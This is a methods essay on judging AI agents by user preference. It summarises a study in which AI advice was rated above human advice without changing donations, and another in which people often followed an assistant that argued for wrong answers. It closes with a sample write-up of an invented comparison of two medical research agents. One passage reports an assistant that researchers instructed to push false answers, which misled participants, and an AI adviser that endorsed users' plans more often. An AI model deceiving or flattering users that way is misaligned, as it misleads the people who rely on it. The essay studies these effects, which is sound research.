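People may prefer one source of advice to another and still act the same way whichever they receive. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others chatted with GPT-5.5, chatted with another participant, or received no advice, and then decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity.

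| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, out of 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Rationality, out of 7 | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The differences in ratings were large, at more than 0.9 standard deviations, while the differences in donations were not significant. There was moderate evidence that AI and human advice led to the same donations, as the data were about five times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. The evidence of no difference between AI advice and no advice was weaker, so a small effect remains possible.

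The most likely explanation is that the AI and human advisers gave similar advice. When they named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. The AI wrote about eight times as many words and endorsed the person's plan more often, which may have raised its ratings without changing its advice. In the same way, if P and Q recommend the same drug, doctors will probably prescribe it whichever report they prefer.

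The experiment only partly applies to side-by-side judgments, because each person rated a single adviser. There is also no correct amount to give to charity, so the AI's advice could still have been better even though donations didn't change.

Behaviour can be a worse guide than ratings. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five science and reasoning questions with an AI assistant. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer. The table compares assistants that had always been right with those that had always been wrong.

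| Fifth question | Told the correct answers along the way? | Switched, assistant always right before | Switched, assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the person was sure about and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person was sure about and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

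People who learned the correct answers followed the bad assistant less, while those who didn't followed it about as often as the good one (the gap between 38 and 48 percent was not significant). But people sometimes rated the two assistants differently even when they followed them about equally often. In the experiment in the table's second row, people who never saw the correct answers still reported that the bad assistant had been wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Even in the first row, people rated the bad assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, then followed it 61 percent of the time.

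If specialists keep using P, that is weak evidence that P is accurate unless they find out when it is wrong. The results may overstate the danger for a side-by-side panel, because most participants were students, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for false answers, and nobody saw a second assistant's answer. When two reports contradict each other, the reader at least has a reason to check. But participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

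To record later behaviour, the group could give its experts both agents for a month, randomly vary which one appears first on the screen, and log which one they open for real questions. The seven experts who already use P may stay with it out of habit, so the group should report their results separately. It should also record whether experts acted on the answers and later check whether those answers were right. If most experts switch to Q because it is faster, a prediction that they will use P would be wrong, though their votes on P's writing could still be right.

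### When preference is what matters

One objection to these checks is that preference can be a legitimate outcome in itself. If a company wants to know which of two agents its staff would rather use, their preference answers the question directly, just as people can choose a typeface without showing that they write better in it. An accurate agent is also no help if staff avoid using it. Even Elhassan and colleagues call preference a useful measure of overall liking.

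This reply is right about experience, and about any choice between agents that are both accurate enough for the job. It is weaker when the preference depends on a mistaken belief. An expert who wants P because it seems more accurate may change their mind after reading the pharmacist's results. The group can check this by showing the experts those results and asking again which agent they want. If they still choose P, they want it for other reasons, and the group can report that preference without claiming P is more accurate.

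The reply also assumes that the people who choose bear the consequences. A doctor may enjoy P's short reports, but the patient takes the drug, so the group needs the fact check even if every doctor on the panel prefers P.

### Writing up the invented study

*ATune* (2026), a paper on AI photo editing, is a good example of how to report a preference study briefly. It gives the number of raters (157), answers (9,253) and pairs (1,837), states that it excludes the 9.8 percent of answers that were ties, and calculates intervals that allow for differences between raters and between photographs. It also includes a comparison that its own system lost. Its edits won 50.5 percent of the votes against Claude Opus 5 (interval 46.8 to 54.2 percent), and the paper calls the two equal. Calling them equal is reasonable if the researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of five points doesn't matter.

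Below is a possible write-up of the invented study. It includes the pharmacist's check and the details assumed earlier about the experts and their "neither" answers.

> Twelve specialists compared reports by research agents P and Q on five medical questions, without knowing which agent wrote which, giving 60 comparisons on each criterion. Both agents received the same five prompts and no follow-ups. On accuracy, P won 27 comparisons, Q won 18 and neither won 15, so P's win difference was +15 points (interval −24 to +54). On transparency, P won 14, Q won 36 and neither won 10, a difference of −37 points (−75 to +2). On experience, P won 31, Q won 20 and neither won 9, a difference of +18 points (−23 to +60). We fixed the questions, the treatment of "neither" and the method for the intervals before voting began. The intervals allow for three tests and assume a correlation of 0.3 between one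 expert's votes, but they do not cover differences between questions. No criterion has a clear winner, and the strongest sign of a difference is Q's lead on transparency. P's lead on accuracy came entirely from the seven experts who already use P. An independent check found 11 errors in 100 of P's claims and 9 in 100 of Q's, and six of the "neither" answers on accuracy meant that both reports were wrong. These results do not show that the agents are equal, or which one other specialists would prefer. The appendix contains the prompts and every expert's votes.

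The left-hand column below is an overclaiming version of the same results.

| Overclaiming write-up | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Medical experts prefer P." | It merges three criteria, hides Q's lead on transparency and generalizes from twelve people, seven of whom already used P. |
| "P is more accurate, winning 60 percent of comparisons." | P won 45 percent of comparisons. The 60 percent leaves out the "neither" answers. The votes also measure how accurate P seemed, and the fact check did not find fewer errors in its reports. |
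| "P also offers a better experience, with a 61 percent win rate." | It gives no interval, and the lead could be chance. The experts read reports but never used the agents. |
| "The agents did not differ significantly in transparency, so both are equally open." | A result that misses significance doesn't show equality. The interval includes a lead of 75 points for Q. |
| "Hospitals that adopt P can expect better decisions." | Nobody measured decisions, or whether doctors would go on using P. |
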